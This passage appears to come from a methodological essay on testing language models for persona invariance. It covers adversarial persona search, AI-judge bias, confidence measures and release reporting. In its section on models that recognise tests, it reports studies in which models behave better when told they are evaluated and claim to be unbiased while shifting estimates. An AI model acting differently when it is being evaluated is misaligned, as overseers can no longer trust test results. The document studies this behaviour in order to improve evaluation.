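Random sampling is good for estimating an average but inefficient for finding rare failures. Fluri and colleagues compared it with a guided search that kept modifying chess positions to make the engine contradict itself. The guided search found severe contradictions in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random sampling, although it found fewer small ones.

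In another of their experiments, a model predicted whether a legal case involved a human rights violation. Rephrasing a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its verdict, but rephrasing the fact that had received the most attention in the model flipped half of its "no violation" verdicts. A developer with access to a model's internals could similarly look for the parts of a persona description that most affect the model's verdicts.

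Language models can also write difficult personas. For each question, Akpinar and colleagues had the tested model invent a user who would make it hard to answer accurately, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks powerful institutions have manipulated academic records. With these users, Claude Sonnet 3's accuracy on trivia fell from 87.6% to 42.0%, while Claude Sonnet 3.5's fell only from 92.8% to 92.4%. Claude Sonnet 3 scored 60.0% with random users, so testing only with them would have missed much of its weakness.

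*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) automates the search for personas that cause failures. A language model rewrites the persona of a simulated user so that a coding agent fails more tests. But the rewriting instructions allow the simulated user to leave out or misstate details of the task, which could make it harder for anyone. A search for failures of invariance should change only the identity assigned to the model and keep the question the same.

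The worst score found in a search over personas is partly due to chance. Suppose 100 personas all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each answers a different random set of 100 questions. Their scores will have a standard deviation of 4 points, so the best will typically be about 90% and the worst about 70%. The PSS would be about 0.78, even though the personas are equally accurate. The tester should therefore retest the worst persona on new questions and report the new result.

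### Long conversations

Most persona tests consist of a single question, so they end before the model has had time to settle into a role. But Lampinen and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a topic could fall sharply over a long scripted conversation.

A tester could ask the same question at the start of a conversation, after ten turns and after 50. If the model changes its judgment more often in later turns, the cause might be the persona or the length of the conversation, so the test also needs equally long conversations without a persona. Ideally, the tester would ask each test question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the model's earlier answers can't influence its later ones.

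The user in these conversations should sometimes pressure the model, for example by objecting when it breaks character to give a correct answer. A tester can write such turns in advance, but a simulated user that reacts to each reply would be more realistic.

### Free-text answers and AI judges

Verdicts are easy to compare when the model has to answer "yes" or "no". Most real answers are longer, so a person or program has to extract the verdict first. If the right answer is the Danube, simple text matching could reject the misspelling "Danoob" from a model playing a pirate. It could also accept a response that mentions the Danube but gives another river as the answer.

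Testers therefore often use a language model as the judge, but judges have biases of their own. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents a file of responses to grade. One model had written all of them, but labels attributed them to different models. Every agent gave higher scores to responses labelled as coming from a more capable model. Telling the agents to rate fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

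A judge that knows the persona might expect a professor to be right and a five-year-old to be wrong. The tester should hide the persona's name, but the style of the answer may still reveal the persona. As a safeguard, the judge can extract the verdict without rating the answer, and a program can then compare it with the other verdicts.

Repeating prompts doesn't remove a judge's consistent mistakes. Suppose the judge always misreads the verdict on 6% of questions when the model answers as a pirate, and on a different 2% when it answers as its default self. The corrected flip rate would then be 8% even if the model's real verdicts never changed. To detect this, people should read a sample of answers from every persona and compare their labels with the judge's. The tester can also write the same verdict in several voices and check that the judge reads it the same way each time.

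To catch omissions in longer answers, the tester could list the main facts a good answer should include and count how many appear under each persona. A model playing a five-year-old should give a shorter answer, so some omissions are fine. The main concern is one-sided omissions, such as when a model playing a health adviser mentions a supplement's benefits but never its risks.

### Models that recognise tests

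A persona test can look artificial, especially if it consists of exam questions. If a model detects that it is being tested and answers more carefully than usual, the measured flip rate will be lower than the rate in ordinary use.

Models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. But recognising a test on request doesn't mean that a model does so unprompted, or that it acts differently as a result.

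Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and said the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Many models shifted their estimates towards the side that would trigger the donation, often while claiming to be unbiased. When the researchers added a note saying the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias shrank for almost all the models and nearly disappeared for Claude Opus 4.7. A persona's influence on factual answers might also shrink when models are told they are being evaluated, though nobody seems to have tested this.

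Other evidence is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on its answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that recognising a test and behaving differently in one were only weakly connected, but it studied the behaviour in depth in only one model.

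Asking a model afterwards whether it noticed that it was being tested doesn't show what it had recognised while answering, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* points out. Its chain of thought may not mention the test either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from real ones in their internal activations.

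Betley and colleagues' note suggests a simple check for personas. The tester could run the whole test with and without an announcement that it is a test. If the announcement lowers the flip rate, the model behaves better when told it is being tested, so the tester should make the prompts as realistic as possible and trust the higher flip rate. If the flip rate stays the same, being tested might not affect the model's answers, or the model might have recognised the test both times.

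Testers could take realistic prompts from real conversations, with the users' permission, and change only the persona. They should also include the product's usual system prompt. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, adding the public system prompt for Anthropic's chat app more than halved the bias of two Claude models, so a test without it would have overestimated the app's bias.

Developers have another option because they can change a model's activations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved as it did with real users. The paper calls test awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument" and reports that an outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment because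 the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Models that can recognise alignment tests can probably recognise factual quizzes too.

### Same verdict, different confidence

A model can favor the same verdict under two personas but give it much less consistently under one. Suppose it answers "no" in 95% of default runs and 60% of runs as a five-year-old. A tester who compared only the most common answer from each set would report no flip. The corrected flip rate, which uses individual runs, is (0.95 − 0.60)², or about 12%.

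How confidently a model words its answer also matters to users. "Definitely not" and "I don't think so" give the same verdict, but someone deciding whether to mix two medicines might follow only the first.

One way to measure invariance is to ask the model for a number. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for a one-word answer and a confidence from 0 to 10. Fluri and colleagues asked for probabilities of future events, such as whether Cavendish bananas' share of world exports would fall below half by 2035. They counted a strong violation when different wordings of a question produced probabilities more than 20 points apart. GPT-4 had strong violations on 12.5% of questions and GPT-3.5 on 30.8%. They also asked the identical question four times and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of these violations.

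Stated confidence is harder to interpret under a persona. A boastful character may say 10 out of 10 for everything, and a shy one may never go above 6, which could be acceptable as part of the voice. Measuring how often the model gives each verdict over repeated runs is safer. A developer who can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" can compare those without sampling. Truth probes could add evidence about the model's internal judgment, but they are too unreliable during role-play to replace behavioural tests.

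### What would justify a claim before release?

A developer shouldn't claim that a model is "persona-invariant" without saying which questions and personas the claim covers. A test could support a claim such as "On 3,000 science and health questions, with one-sentence personas of kinds absent from training, the flip rate was below 1% with 95% confidence. After a search, the worst persona we found had a flip rate of 4% on new questions." This tells app builders roughly what to expect, and other researchers can check it.

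To support such a claim, the developer should publish:

- the questions, or a way to sample similar ones, and the personas used in training and testing;
- raw and corrected flip rates, with refusals included and confidence limits that allow for repeated questions and personas;
- accuracy with no persona and under each kind of persona, with flips towards and away from the right answer shown separately;
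- results for long conversations and for personas placed before and after the question;
- agreement between the AI judge and human readers for each kind of persona;
- results in the product itself, with and without an announcement that the prompts are a test.

Li and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of test awareness alongside safety evaluations, and reports of invariance tests should include one too. If a model easily recognises the test, a low flip rate is weaker evidence that its judgments stay the same in ordinary use.

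Invariance to user cues needs to be tested and reported separately, because an improvement on one consistency check may not carry over to another. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong contradictions between the answers to the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong contradictions between answers to different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

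The acceptable flip rate depends on the use. A 1% rate would matter little in a trivia game, but an app that answers a million medical questions a month could give 10,000 answers that would have been different without its persona. For medical use, every persona should meet the limit, not just the average across personas.

The claim also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. An update to ChatGPT-3.5 in 2023 made it less stable across personas, so a developer should rerun the test on each new version. After release, the developer could use the four-answer design from Princeton to check whether the flip rate in real accounts matches the rate measured before release.
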